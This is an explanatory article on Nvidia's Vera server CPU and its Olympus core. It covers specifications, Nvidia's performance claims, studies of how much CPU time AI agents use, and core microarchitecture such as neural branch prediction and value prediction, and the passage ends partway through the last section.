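# Nvidia's Vera CPU and Olympus core: architecture, performance claims and use in chip design

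## What is Vera, and what did Nvidia publish in July 2026?

Vera is a server central processing unit (CPU) from Nvidia, the company best known for the graphics processing units (GPUs) that train and run AI models. It has 88 cores, built to an in-house Nvidia design called Olympus. Nvidia sells Vera both paired with its Rubin GPUs and in servers without GPUs, where it competes with processors from Intel and AMD.

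### What a server CPU does beside a GPU

A GPU performs the same arithmetic on thousands of numbers at once, which suits the matrix multiplications inside a neural network, but it handles work badly when each step depends on the result of the last. The CPU does that work, running the operating system, fetching data from storage and the network, sending it to the GPU and scheduling what runs next. According to ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA’s Vera CPU in Detail*, Nvidia moves as much parallel work to its GPUs as it realistically can, and needs a fast CPU for the rest, which is serial and sensitive to delay. AI agents, in which a model runs code and calls other software, add more CPU work.

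The ratio of CPUs to GPUs varies by machine. The Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack-sized computer, combines 36 Vera CPUs with 72 Rubin GPUs. NVIDIA (2026) also announced a rack of 256 liquid-cooled Vera CPUs, which it rates for more than 22,500 separate software environments at once. That is one environment per core, since 256 CPUs with 88 cores each have 22,528 cores in total.

A CPU runs a program as a stream of instructions, each a small step such as adding two numbers or loading a value from memory. A processor's instruction set is the list of instructions it accepts, and a program compiled for one set does not run directly on a processor that uses another. Intel and AMD server CPUs use the x86 instruction set, while Vera uses Armv9.2, a version of the rival set from the British company Arm.

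A core is one of the independent processing units on a CPU. A hardware thread is a stream of instructions that a core can run at the same time as another. Each Olympus core runs up to two threads, so Vera can run up to 176. A core works in clock cycles, the ticks of an electrical signal, and a 3 GHz clock ticks three billion times a second. Instructions per cycle (IPC) is the number of instructions a core completes in each clock cycle. A core's speed in instructions per second is its IPC multiplied by its clock rate, so a designer can make a core faster by raising either number. With Olympus, Nvidia has focused mostly on raising IPC.

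A core may wait hundreds of cycles for a value from main memory. Cache is small, fast memory on the chip that keeps copies of data a program is likely to need soon. Each core has its own L1 and L2 caches, and all the cores share the larger L3.

Vera consists of several chiplets, small pieces of silicon joined in a package to make one processor. There are six, according to the live report in ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera CPU at Hot Chips 2026* (2026). All 88 cores sit on a single compute die, and the other pieces handle memory and input and output, whereas AMD spreads the cores of its server chips over as many as 16 chiplets. Calling Vera "monolithic" is therefore correct only for the cores, the cache and the wiring between them.

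### Grace and Vera compared

Vera replaces Grace, the 72-core CPU that Nvidia has paired with its two previous generations of data-centre GPU. NVIDIA (2026) put Grace shipments at nearly 2.5 million by the end of May 2026. The figures below come from ServeTheHome's *Diving Deeper on NVIDIA’s Vera CPU*, published the same day as the white paper.

| | Grace | Vera |
|---|---|---|
| Core design | Arm Neoverse V2 | Nvidia Olympus |
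| Cores | 72 | 88 |
| Hardware threads | 72 | 176 |
| L2 cache per core | 1 MB | 2 MB |
| Shared L3 cache | 114 MB | 164 MB |
| Memory bandwidth | up to 512 GB/s | up to 1.2 TB/s |
| Memory capacity | up to 480 GB | up to 1.5 TB |
| Link to the GPU (NVLink-C2C) | 900 GB/s | 1.8 TB/s |
| Power (TDP) | 250 W | 250–450 W |

The number of cores rose by only 22%, while memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves between memory and the chip, more than doubled. Each core's share of bandwidth therefore rose from about 7 GB/s to nearly 14 GB/s. ServeTheHome's March article listed 162 MB of L3 cache, but Nvidia's July documents list 164 MB.

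Thermal design power (TDP) is the heat that a server's cooling must be able to remove from the processor in sustained use. Server makers can set Vera's TDP anywhere in the range shown, and Nvidia estimates that the memory modules draw another 30 to 40 W. XPU.pub's *Nvidia GTC 2025 Roundup* (2025) and PC Gamer's *Nvidia reveals Vera, a new CPU with 'custom' cores* (2025) both reported that Nvidia presented Vera as a 50 W part in March 2025. The range in the white paper is five to nine times as high, so articles that still give 50 W are out of date.

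### Why Olympus matters, and why it is not Nvidia's first core

Arm sells two kinds of licence. A company can buy a finished core design and put copies of it on its own chip, as Nvidia did with the Neoverse V2 in Grace. Or it can license only the instruction set and design its own core to execute it, as Nvidia did with Olympus. A finished design carries less risk, but any competitor can buy the same one. ServeTheHome's March article gives three reasons for Nvidia's switch to its own core: Nvidia could tune the core for AI work, it pays Arm much lower royalties, and it has a distinctive product it can sell to customers who do not want a GPU with it.

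Performance was probably another reason. XPU.pub estimated in 2025 that Arm's newest cores had about 30% higher IPC than the Neoverse V2. With 88 of those cores instead of Grace's 72, Vera would have been about 60% faster than Grace, but Nvidia was promising twice Grace's performance. Nvidia now puts the IPC gain of Olympus at 50%. At the same clock rate, that would make Vera about 1.8 times as fast as Grace (1.5 × 88/72), and the rest of the promised doubling would have to come from the second hardware thread or a faster clock.

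When Nvidia first disclosed that Vera would have 88 "custom" cores and 176 threads, SemiAccurate's *Nvidia Vera Has An Interesting Twist* (2025) leaned "lightly" towards the view that the core was a modified Arm design rather than entirely Nvidia's own. Nvidia has since said it designed the core, Olympus, from the ground up, and ServeTheHome accepts that description.

Olympus is Nvidia's first core for servers and its first of any sort in almost a decade. A more persistent error is to call it the first CPU core Nvidia designed. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia deep dives Vera CPU for AI data centers* does so in its opening sentence, but as a reader pointed out in the comments, Nvidia had already designed the Denver and Carmel cores for its tablet and embedded chips. XPU.pub and ServeTheHome also treat Denver as the predecessor. XPU.pub traces Denver to Stexar, a company Nvidia acquired, some of whose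 engineers still work at Nvidia. Olympus owes little to Denver's unorthodox design, and ServeTheHome finds it broadly similar to other current high-end cores. In July, Nvidia made a narrower claim than the headlines did, and an accurate one, that Vera is the first chip to combine an Nvidia-designed core with Nvidia's on-chip network.

### From first naming to Hot Chips

Nvidia released information about Vera in instalments over more than two years.

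- **2 June 2024.** Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, named Vera in a speech in Taiwan on the eve of the Computex trade show, which King and Savov (2024) date to that Sunday. Data Center Dynamics learned little more than that it would be a new Arm-based CPU. The name honours the astronomer Vera Rubin, as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Rubin revealed as Blackwell successor, powerful Vera CPU coming too* (2024) explained, and the GPU took her surname.
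- **March 2025.** At GTC, its annual conference, Nvidia disclosed the 88 cores, the 176 threads and the name Olympus.
- **5 January 2026.** At the CES trade show in Las Vegas, NVIDIA (2026) launched the Rubin platform, a set of six chips that includes Vera, and declared Rubin to be in full production.
- **16 March 2026.** At GTC, Nvidia launched Vera as a product in its own right. It declared the CPU itself to be in full production and promised systems from partners in the second half of the year.
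- **18 May 2026.** NVIDIA (2026) published a post about an executive's hand delivery of Vera systems to customers. Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Oracle were the early recipients, and Amazon's cloud division received its first in August.
- **31 May 2026.** At GTC Taipei, Nvidia repeated the production claim and moved general availability to "this fall".
- **21 July 2026.** Nvidia published the white paper on Vera's architecture, together with a shorter technical post.
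- **26 July 2026.** Nvidia announced that it was using Vera to design its next CPUs and GPUs.
- **August 2026.** Nvidia's engineers presented the chip at Hot Chips, a yearly conference on processor design.

SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia is putting its Vera CPUs to work alongside AI agents* (2026) dates the chip-design announcement to the night of 26 July, during the Design Automation Conference in Long Beach, California. The article is time-stamped 23:24 Eastern time that day.

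Nvidia said in March that Vera was in "full production", but buyers had to wait until autumn for systems from server makers and cloud companies. The Vera machine that Nvidia benchmarked in July was still a reference system, and it did not meet the availability rules of the standard test Nvidia ran on it.

### What Nvidia claimed in July

GamesBeat's *Nvidia Vera CPU Architecture* evidently reproduces the white paper's text, including its performance figures. Nvidia often calls the rival chip simply "x86" or "competition". In the benchmarks for which it gives a full set-up, the rival is the EPYC 9755, a 128-core processor from AMD's 2024 generation, Turin. The main claims for Vera are these:

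- 1.5 times the IPC of Grace's core, and up to 1.9 times that of the x86 chip when the whole processor is busy
- up to 1.8 times the x86 chip's performance per core, under full load, on four workloads that resemble what agents run, such as Python code and compilation
- 1.8 times the performance in reinforcement learning, the training of a model by trial and reward
- 2.6 times Turin's performance in graph traversal, which means following links through a large network of data, and 1.2 times the competition's on the ClickHouse database
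- more than three times the memory bandwidth in total and more than four times per core, with up to 40% lower peak delay under load
- up to 50% less delay when one core passes data to another
- an estimated score of 925 for two Vera chips against 898 for two EPYC 9755s on the integer half of SPECrate 2026, a standard throughput test that runs many copies of a set of programs at once
- from the announcement of 26 July, up to 1.5 times the performance on selected jobs in two chip-design programs, Cadence Jasper and Synopsys VCS

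### What Nvidia disclosed and what it withheld

The white paper gave much more detail about the core's structure than the spring launches did. It confirmed the sizes of the L1 caches, 64 KB for instructions and 96 KB for data, and the number of execution pipes, the units that carry out instructions. ServeTheHome counts 18. The paper also included Vera's result on each of the 14 programs in the SPEC integer test, with the compiler, its settings and the memory of both machines.

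Nvidia left out several important numbers. ServeTheHome points out that the company gave no size for the reorder buffer, which tracks unfinished instructions so that the core can start later ones early. That size limits how far ahead the core can find work, and engineers usually want it before almost any other figure. Nvidia also did not give the size of the register files, which hold the values those unfinished instructions are using. The company repeated that the branch predictor, the circuit that predicts which path a program will take next, is "neural", but added little about how it works.

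Nvidia did not publish clock speeds either. Performance is IPC multiplied by clock speed, so outsiders cannot check the IPC claims from the July results alone.

The SPEC scores cover integer programs, such as compilers and databases. Nvidia released no dedicated scores for floating-point arithmetic, which handles fractional numbers and dominates scientific computing, although Los Alamos National Laboratory and the Texas Advanced Computing Center are among the institutions that plan to install Vera. SPEC also classes the integer scores as estimates because of the reference hardware.

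The chip-design announcement contained the least detail. NVIDIA named the two programs and said the Synopsys test used equal numbers of cores, but it did not identify the processor that Vera outperformed. ChannelLife noted that NVIDIA also did not disclose the full range of workloads it had tried or any benchmark data beyond the selected cases.

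## Why would AI agents need a faster CPU?

Nvidia's main argument for Vera is that AI agents spend much of their time waiting for a CPU, and that a faster core shortens the wait. The time saved depends on how much of an agent's running time is CPU work. Nvidia has not published that share, but several research groups have measured something close to it.

### One step of an agent

When a programmer asks a coding agent to repair a failing test, the language model, which runs on a GPU, processes the request and produces a tool call, a short structured instruction (here, a command to run the test suite). A program called the harness, such as Claude Code or Codex, then runs the command on the CPU in a sandbox, an isolated environment from which faulty code cannot damage the rest of the machine. The harness adds the output to the conversation, and the model processes it before producing the next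 call. Searches and database queries follow the same steps.

An agent can call the model and its tools many times for a single request. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) collected about 4,300 sessions from 43 developers who used Claude Code and Codex in their daily work. On average, one user request led to 8.8 model calls and 10.8 tool calls, and took 4.3 minutes. The median request needed two tool calls, but one in a hundred needed 113 or more.

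While one agent waits for its tool, the GPU can serve other sessions, but the waiting session still takes up GPU memory. The model stores intermediate results for the text it has already read, called the KV cache, so that it need not process the whole conversation again at every step. In *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads*, Chang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured up to 11 GB of this data for a single Claude Code session with a large model. A slow tool call holds that memory for longer, unless the operator moves the data elsewhere or discards it and recomputes it later.

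### The same work on a deadline

In reinforcement learning, a model learns to program by writing many solutions and receiving a reward for those that work. In the usual arrangement, as NVIDIA described it in March 2026, GPUs generate the programs, and clusters of CPUs build, run and test them. Often a single core handles one program from start to finish. The test results determine the rewards, which the training software uses to update the model before the next round.

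The GPUs run on a tight schedule, and according to Nvidia, some evaluations finish too late to influence the next training step. The work behind those answers is then wasted, and the model takes longer to reach the same quality. Faster cores would get more results in on time and let longer tests finish within the time limit, so a model could learn from a wider range of hard problems. This mechanism is plausible, and it makes the slowest evaluations matter more than the average one. Nvidia claimed in the same post that Vera runs sandboxes up to 1.5 times as fast as competing x86 chips. But the benefit depends on how many evaluations normally arrive late, which Nvidia did not disclose.

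### Nvidia's argument and its session data

In both loops, most steps need the result of the step before. Doubling the number of cores can double the number of agents served, but a script that uses one core will not finish any sooner. Nvidia therefore prioritizes the speed of each core over the number of cores. It prefers to measure that speed as loaded per-core performance, which is the throughput of a fully busy system divided by its number of cores, because cores compete for power, cache and memory bandwidth when the whole chip is busy.

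In August 2026 Nvidia supported the argument with telemetry from 163,594 agent sessions. It described each session by its length (the steps, tool calls and retries needed to finish) and its width (the work running at the same time). Over 97% of sessions had a unique profile. Sessions typically consisted of a long sequential chain with occasional bursts of parallel work, and even during a burst the main agent often had to wait for every branch to finish. In one 33-minute Claude Code session that Nvidia showed, the main agent worked sequentially for most of the run. Nvidia concluded that data-centre operators should buy one balanced CPU rather than several specialised ones.

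Nvidia called the data "production telemetry" but did not say whose sessions they were, when it collected them or how it chose them. It also did not define when two sessions share a profile. Without that definition, the 97% figure means little, because two sessions of several dozen steps will almost always differ somewhere. Variety among sessions is also a weak reason to buy only one kind of CPU, and AMD uses that variety to argue for buying several.

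The claim that agents work sequentially has better support. Zhu and colleagues counted an average of 1.2 tool calls per step across some 357,000 steps, so agents seldom start several tools at once. (A single call can still occupy many cores, as when a compiler builds hundreds of files in parallel.) The bigger weakness in Nvidia's argument is that the sequential path includes the time the model spends running on the GPU. If the model had taken 30 of those 33 minutes, the session would have been just as sequential, but a faster CPU would hardly have shortened it.

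### How much a faster CPU can save

Nvidia's March post appeals to Amdahl's law, which gives the overall gain when only one part of a job speeds up:

overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − f) + f / s)

Here f is the fraction of the original time spent in the part that improves, and s is how many times faster that part becomes. If the job originally took one unit of time, the unchanged part still takes 1 − f, and the improved part takes f / s.

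If a step takes 4 seconds on the GPU and 2 seconds on the CPU, the CPU's share of the time, f, is one third. A 50% faster CPU cuts the 2 seconds to 1.33 and the whole step from 6 seconds to 5.33, so the agent works only 12.5% faster. Even an infinitely fast CPU would leave the 4 seconds on the GPU, so the speedup can't exceed 1 / (1 − f), or 1.5 times.

By the same formula, the CPU matters more as GPUs improve. If a new GPU halves the model's running time, the step spends 2 seconds on each processor, and the faster CPU now yields a gain of 20%.

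### Measurements of tool time

The most cited evidence for a CPU bottleneck is *Towards Understanding, Analyzing, and Optimizing Agentic AI Execution* (Raj, Kundu and colleagues, 2025). In it, researchers from Georgia Tech and Intel ran five agent workloads on two machines, one with a 64-core Intel Xeon and an RTX Pro 6000 GPU, the other with Nvidia's 72-core Grace and a faster H200 GPU. They ran each workload five times. Searching a 115 GB document collection took 81–89% of the total time, and a chemistry tool took 85–88% on large molecules. For a coding agent, running commands and Python took 25–38% on the Intel machine and up to 65% on the Grace machine.

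The paper attributes the rise to the faster GPU, which is consistent with the formula. But the second machine also had a different CPU, so the comparison does not isolate the GPU's effect. The choice of tools also raised the CPU's share. The document search used an exact method, which takes a lot of computation on a large collection, and in a web-search workload a CPU program summarised pages, although a language model could have done it.

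Other studies found that tools took a smaller share of the running time. In *Agentic AI Workload Characterization*, Yuan, Nayak and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Code on five benchmarks with two open models of about 30 billion parameters, using two H100 GPUs. Tools took 2–29% of the running time, and the model took the rest. Kundu, of Intel, also co-wrote this study, so the difference probably reflects the workloads and machines more than a vendor's commercial interest.

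Most results for coding agents lie between these extremes. In *Not All AI Agents Are Equal*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) called Google's Gemini 3 Flash over the network and ran the tools on a 24-processor virtual machine. Local tools took 39% of the time in coding, 62% in document retrieval and 10.5% in web search. *AgentCgroup* (2026) reports averages of 19.8% and 34.9% for coding agents with two different models, with individual tasks ranging from 0 to 86%. *TomasuLLM* (2026) reports 35% on SWE-bench Verified, which uses real software bugs, and 40% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which uses command-line tasks. In *Rethinking AI Cloud Infrastructure for Agentic Serving Systems* (2026), tools account for 13–48% of the time and the harness for up to another 9%.

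The last column below applies the formula to these shares for a CPU 1.5 times as fast. It assumes that all tool time shrinks in proportion.

| Measurement | Workload | Share of time in tools | Highest possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | Five mixed benchmarks | 2–29% | 1–11% |
| Choi and colleagues | Web search | 10.5% | 4% |
| *AgentCgroup* | Coding, averages for two models | 20–35% | 7–13% |
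| *Rethinking AI Cloud Infrastructure* | Several datasets and harnesses | 13–48% | 5–19% |
| *TomasuLLM* | Coding and command line | 35–40% | 13–15% |
| Choi and colleagues | Coding | 39% | 15% |
| Raj and colleagues | Coding | 25–65% | 9–28% |
| Choi and colleagues | Document retrieval | 62% | 26% |
| Raj and colleagues | Document retrieval | 81–89% | 37–42% |

These gains are upper limits because not all tool time is CPU time. The highest share of tool time that Yuan and colleagues measured, on a benchmark of general research questions, came largely from waiting for web pages. They also counted calls to subagents as tool time, although a subagent spends part of that time running a model on the GPU. In the study by Chang and colleagues, tools or environments took at least as much time as the model in five of ten applications. The largest share was 90%, in an application that automates machine-learning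 research, but that time was spent on experiments that ran on GPUs.

In the developers' sessions that Zhu and colleagues collected, calls of more than a minute made up 4% of all tool calls but 85% of tool time. For Claude Code, they calculated each call's duration from its start and return times, so the figure includes any waiting. How much a faster core would help therefore depends on whether those long calls were, for example, compiling code or waiting for a remote server.

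The table leaves out start-up time. *AgentCgroup* reports that preparing the container (the package of software in which the sandbox runs) and starting the agent take 31–48% of the full task time. A faster CPU might shorten some of that, but so might preparing containers in advance.

### Core speed against core count

*CPU Micro-Architectural Characteristic Sensitivity Study on CPU-Side Agentic Task Latency* (Adiletta, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested Nvidia's central claim more directly. At Brown University, the researchers recorded a model's responses on 39 Terminal-Bench tasks and replayed them on a desktop Intel chip, so that every run made the same tool calls. They subtracted the simulated GPU time and varied one property of the CPU at a time.

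For a single agent, core speed mattered more than core count, as Nvidia argues. Raising the clock from 2.5 to 5.5 GHz made the median task 1.154 times as fast. Going from one core to four made it at most 1.049 times as fast, and going from four to eight added almost nothing. With eight agents on eight cores, the higher clock made the median task 1.341 times as fast. This larger gain with eight agents doesn't appear in average task times, where the speedup was about 1.21 times for one agent and 1.19 times for eight.

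These gains are all small for a clock 2.2 times as fast. For the single agent's median result, the formula gives an f of about one quarter, which suggests that only a quarter of the time outside the GPU depended on the core's clock. If tools take 40% of an agent's time and a quarter of that depends on core speed, a core 1.5 times as fast makes the agent only about 3% faster. This is a rough estimate from one benchmark on a desktop chip. It may also understate the gain from Olympus, because a core with higher IPC can reduce stalls that a faster clock does not. NVIDIA argued in July that agent software needs higher IPC and "not frequency alone".

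In the Brown experiments, halving the memory speed changed a single agent's median time by only about 1%, so Vera's extra bandwidth would do little for a lone coding agent. Competition between agents had a larger effect. With eight agents running, each on its own core, the median task took 20% longer than with one. Chang and colleagues had found a similar slowdown on a 128-core allocation, where eight Codex sandboxes ran 1.22 times slower when they shared all the cores than when each had its own 16. Both results support Nvidia's practice of measuring cores under load.

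There is still no accepted benchmark for this kind of work. In October, *Our first step at defining a CPU benchmark for agentic AI* (Roach, 2026) presented a first attempt designed to measure throughput without a GPU.

### Is an "agentic CPU" a distinct kind of chip?

Mann (2026), in *There's no such thing as an agentic CPU*, an opinion piece for The Register, argued that agents do not need a distinct kind of CPU. An agent connects a model to the same applications that servers have run for decades. Some of these benefit from memory bandwidth, some from a large shared cache, and others from a high clock speed or many cores. Mann pointed out that the chips sold for agents differ widely. Arm's "AGI CPU" has 136 cores without multithreading and Amazon's Graviton 5 has 192, while Vera has 88.

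AMD also bases its argument on the variety of agent work. It says some stages need more cores and others need higher frequencies, so customers should choose a portfolio of CPUs to match. AMD has an obvious commercial interest in this advice because it sells many CPU models, as Nvidia does in recommending a single design. The measurements support AMD on the narrower point that agent workloads differ, since a CPU upgrade that greatly speeds up document retrieval would make little difference to web search.

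AMD has also argued that, at scale, the number of agents running at once matters more than the delay for each one. Mann reported AMD's projection that a 100 kW rack of its upcoming 256-core chips would have 3.3 times the throughput of a Vera rack. Raj and colleagues provide some independent evidence that core count matters. When they doubled the number of simultaneous coding tasks from 64 to 128, more than the number of cores on either machine, the average command took 1.53 times as long on the Intel CPU and 1.94 times as long on Grace. The model's time on the GPUs rose by only 6–18%. Once every core has work, throughput is the number of cores multiplied by the speed of each, so Vera's 88 cores must each be about 1.45 times as fast as the cores of a 128-core chip to match its throughput.

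The two companies are therefore measuring performance against different goals. Fast cores benefit a developer waiting for one agent, or a training run with a deadline. An operator running thousands of non-urgent background agents may care more about the total work completed per watt. AMD has promoted "agents per watt" as a measure, which Techzine considers useful but expects vendors to adapt to suit themselves.

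Software can also shorten the wait. Choi and colleagues made CPU-sensitive tasks up to 5.4 times as fast by controlling when tools could start and how many cores each received. *TomasuLLM* describes a system that runs likely tool calls before the model issues them. These methods don't need a new processor, but they would reduce the tool time that a faster one could save.

Some also doubt that Nvidia designed Vera for agents. In Tom's Hardware's *AMD VP and chief Zen architect rebuke claims*, AMD's side says Nvidia did not "magically know four years ago that agentic was going to be a thing". Nvidia named Vera in June 2024, well before it began to market the chip for agents. xpu.pub's *Nvidia Vera's High-Bandwidth Architecture Targets the Agentic-AI Era* calls the agent story "retconning", a new explanation fitted to an existing design, and describes Vera's primary role as moving data for GPUs.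 It still rates Vera as a powerful general-purpose processor, and places Nvidia at least one generation ahead of its rivals if the company is right about how server workloads are changing.

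## How does the Olympus core do more work per clock cycle?

Olympus raises instructions per clock (IPC) by handling more instructions in parallel than the core in Grace at almost every stage, and by making guesses that keep the extra hardware busy when a program would otherwise have to wait. Apart from some of the guessing, the design is conventional. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Vera CPU Performance Claims And Olympus Core Architecture Revealed* puts the front end's width in the same range as that of Apple's M5-class cores.

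A pipeline works like an assembly line, with different instructions in different stages at the same time. The core predicts which instructions come next, fetches them from the cache, decodes them, holds them until their inputs are ready, executes them and records the results. NVIDIA's *Olympus CPU Core Software Optimization Guide* (2025), a manual for programmers, gives the most precise public account of these stages. It is an early version (0.7), published eleven months before the white paper, but it lists the core's execution units and the number of cycles each instruction takes. Those lists settle several disagreements among later reports.

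### Branch prediction

A branch is an instruction that can send the program to a different address. An "if" statement compiles to a conditional branch, which either jumps (the branch is "taken") or lets the program continue with the next instruction. The core determines the outcome only when it executes the branch, many cycles after fetching it. To avoid waiting, it predicts the outcome and continues along the predicted path. A correct prediction causes no delay, but after a wrong one the core has to discard everything it fetched after the branch and start again from the right address.

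Much of the benefit of a wide core depends on its branch predictor, because wrong predictions take away a larger share of a wide core's peak throughput than of a narrow one's. Suppose, for illustration, that one instruction in five is a branch, the predictor is right 98% of the time and each error wastes 15 cycles. The core then makes one error in every 250 instructions. A core that can complete five instructions per cycle needs 50 cycles for those 250 and loses another 15, so it averages 3.8 instructions per cycle, or 77% of its peak. A core twice as wide needs 25 cycles and loses the same 15, so it averages 6.25, or 62.5% of its peak. If the predictor's accuracy rises to 99%, the wide core's average rises to 7.7.

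Taken branches, which jump to instructions elsewhere in memory, also limit how fast the core can fetch. A simple front end stops at a taken branch and resumes at the new address in the next cycle. If the code jumps once every five instructions, that front end supplies at most five per cycle, even if the decoder could accept more. Nvidia states that Olympus can sustain two taken branches per cycle "with zero penalty". In the same code, that would supply ten instructions per cycle, the most Olympus can decode. The core finds the new addresses in branch target buffers, tables of where each branch jumped before, which Nvidia made significantly larger.

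### What "neural" prediction means

Nvidia calls its branch predictor "neural" but has not disclosed how it works. The best-known published method is the perceptron predictor, which Daniel Jiménez and Calvin Lin described in 2001. A perceptron is about the simplest possible neural network, a single weighted sum. The predictor records recent branch outcomes as +1 for taken and −1 for not taken, and multiplies each by a weight:

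y = w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here x₁ is the most recent outcome, x₂ the one before it, and so on. The weight w₀ is a bias representing the branch's general tendency. The predictor chooses "taken" if y is at least zero, and "not taken" otherwise. A large positive weight means this branch usually goes the same way as an earlier one, and a large negative weight means it usually goes the opposite way. A weight near zero means the earlier branch is irrelevant.

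The following example uses four earlier branches.

| | Bias | Latest branch | Two back | Three back | Four back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | +1 | +2 | −3 | 0 | −1 |
| Outcome | +1 (always) | +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| Product | +1 | +2 | +3 | 0 | −1 |

The products add up to 5, so the prediction is "taken". If the branch two back had also been taken, its product would have been −3 instead of +3, making the sum −1 and the prediction "not taken".

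Training takes only addition and subtraction. Suppose all four earlier branches were taken, so the prediction is "not taken", but the program jumps. The predictor then adds 1 to every weight whose input matched the actual outcome and subtracts 1 from the others. Here all the inputs were +1, so the weights become +2, +3, −2, +1 and 0. The next time the same history occurs, the sum is 4 and the prediction is correct.

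This method can use a long history with little storage. A table with one entry for every possible sequence of 30 outcomes would need more than a billion entries, while a perceptron needs 31 weights for each branch. But a weighted sum cannot represent every pattern. For example, it cannot learn a branch that jumps exactly when two earlier branches went different ways.

According to the white paper, as reproduced by GamesBeat, Nvidia's neural predictor handles branches that conventional history-based methods find hard, picks up "longer-range" behaviour and statistical bias, and works alongside other special-purpose predictors. That description could fit a perceptron or another design. Tom's Hardware suggests that Nvidia may have built on BranchNet, an academic neural predictor. Nvidia's talk at Hot Chips, a month after the white paper, added nothing on the subject, according to ServeTheHome.

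The details of the predictor, which Nvidia calls "novel", may be new, but the general idea is not. In *NVIDIA’s Vera Whitepaper Has a Thread Loose*, on the processor-analysis site Chips and Cheese, Cozma and Lam (2026) point out that AMD shipped perceptron predictors in its Piledriver core in 2012 and later in its original Zen core. AMD then moved away from the method. In Zen 2, the perceptron made only an initial prediction, which a TAGE predictor could overrule. TAGE keeps several tables, each indexed by a different length of recent history, and uses the prediction from the table with the longest matching history. AMD credited TAGE with 30% fewer wrong predictions. Cozma and Lam think that Zen 5, the core in Turin, probably uses TAGE alone. A neural predictor is therefore not necessarily more accurate, and comparing the two chips' predictors would require error rates for the same programs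 on both.

### Fetching and decoding

The core uses a predicted address to read instructions from its L1 instruction cache. Olympus fetches up to 16 instructions per cycle and puts them in a queue that holds 48. The decoder takes up to ten instructions per cycle from the queue.

Olympus fetches 16 instructions per cycle, or 64 bytes, because instructions in Arm's 64-bit instruction set are 32 bits long. The "64" in the instruction set's name refers to the size of the registers and addresses. ServeTheHome incorrectly gives the instruction length as 64 bits, which would make 128 bytes per cycle. In March, NVIDIA had described Olympus as having "10-wide instruction fetch and decode", which is correct for the decoder but understates the fetch width.

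The fetch unit is wider than the decoder so it can catch up after an interruption. When both run at full speed, the queue between them gains six instructions per cycle and fills from empty in eight cycles. If fetching then stops, for instance because the next instructions are not in the L1 cache, the full queue can supply the decoder for almost five cycles.

The decoder translates instructions into internal commands, which Nvidia calls macro-operations. Some macro-operations later split into two micro-operations, the units of work that the execution hardware accepts. Processors can also fuse neighbouring instructions, such as a comparison and the branch that depends on it, into one operation. ServeTheHome reports that the Olympus queue can deliver ten fused instructions per cycle, so the core may sometimes process more than ten of the program's original instructions per cycle.

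Arm's fixed instruction length makes a wide decoder easier to build. Instructions start at bytes 0, 4, 8 and so on, so the hardware can decode them in parallel. An x86 instruction can be 1 to 15 bytes long, so the decoder has to find where one ends before it can confirm where the next begins. Tom's Hardware compares the ten decoders in Olympus with eight in Zen 5, but xpu.pub notes that Zen 5 has only four for each thread. AMD makes up for this with a cache of about 6,000 already decoded operations, which can supply each thread with six instructions per cycle. Programs that jump around a large body of code, such as compilers, often miss this cache and fall back on the four decoders.

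Such comparisons still favour Arm a little, as a reader of Tom's Hardware pointed out. A single x86 instruction can load a value from memory and add it to another, which takes two instructions on Arm, so an Arm core must decode more instructions to do the same work. Arm's own Neoverse V3, the successor to the design in Grace, has the same width, with ten decoders according to xpu.pub.

### Renaming and out-of-order execution

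A program keeps the values it is working on in registers, small storage slots inside the core. Arm programs have 31 general-purpose registers, so compilers reuse them often. Two unrelated calculations may both put their results in register 1. Without renaming, the later one would have to wait until the earlier one had finished with the register. Register renaming avoids this wait by assigning each result a new physical register, and the core has many more of these than the program can name. Olympus can rename up to ten operations per cycle, the same number it can decode.

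Renaming also lets Olympus copy a value from one register to another without using an execution unit. The core points both register names at the same physical register, a technique called move elimination.

Next, the core sends the operations to the out-of-order part of the pipeline. According to the guide, it can send ten macro-operations per cycle when one thread is running, or five per thread when two are. Some kinds of operation have lower limits, such as six per cycle for vector operations and three for conditional branches whose direction varies. Each operation starts once its inputs are ready, even if older operations are still waiting. The reorder buffer tracks the original order, and the core makes results final only in that order. After a wrong prediction, the core can therefore discard the later operations before their results become final.

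The size of the reorder buffer matters because a slow operation at its head blocks everything behind it. If a load from main memory takes 300 cycles and the core adds ten operations per cycle, the buffer would need room for 3,000 operations to keep the core going until the data arrives. A buffer with 320 entries would be full after 32 cycles. Prediction and prefetching help because they shorten or hide waits that the buffer is too small to cover.

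*Initial Olympus scheduling model* (Ricardo Jesus, 2025) proposed a public description of the core for LLVM, a widely used set of compiler tools that uses such descriptions to choose a good order for instructions. The file lists a reorder buffer of 320 entries and a ten-cycle penalty for a wrong branch prediction. Nvidia's guide gives neither value, and according to a note in the file, anything missing from the guide comes from the existing model of the Neoverse V2, Grace's core. Both values therefore describe Grace's core at best. Nvidia says only that the Olympus buffer is "large".

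### Memory renaming and value prediction

Out-of-order execution finds work that does not depend on a waiting instruction. It cannot help when every instruction needs the result of the one before. Olympus has two techniques for such chains, and a short example shows how they differ. Suppose that a shop's program does the following:

1. It stores the address of a customer's record in a temporary slot in memory.
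2. It loads the address back from the slot.
3. It loads the customer's tax rate from the record at that address.
4. It adds 1 to the tax rate.

Programs store and reload values like this all the time, because they run out of registers or pass data from one function to another. In Olympus, a load takes four cycles if the data is in the L1 cache, and an addition takes one. Not counting the store, the chain takes at least nine cycles: four to reload the address, four to load the tax rate and one to add.

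Memory renaming removes the wait for the temporary slot. The core predicts that the reload will return the value the program has just stored there, which is still in a register. It passes that value straight to the load of the tax rate, so the chain takes five cycles instead of nine. The reload still runs in the background to check the prediction.

Value prediction can remove the wait for the tax rate as well. If that load has returned 20 every time, the core can predict 20 again and do the addition at once, then check the prediction when the value arrives from memory. A correct prediction means the result was ready after one cycle, but after a wrong one the core has to redo the work that used the wrong value. Because redoing work takes time, a practical predictor makes a prediction only when a value has been very stable, and most values that a program computes are not. The benefit is largest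 when the load misses the caches, because a correct prediction then avoids a wait of hundreds of cycles.

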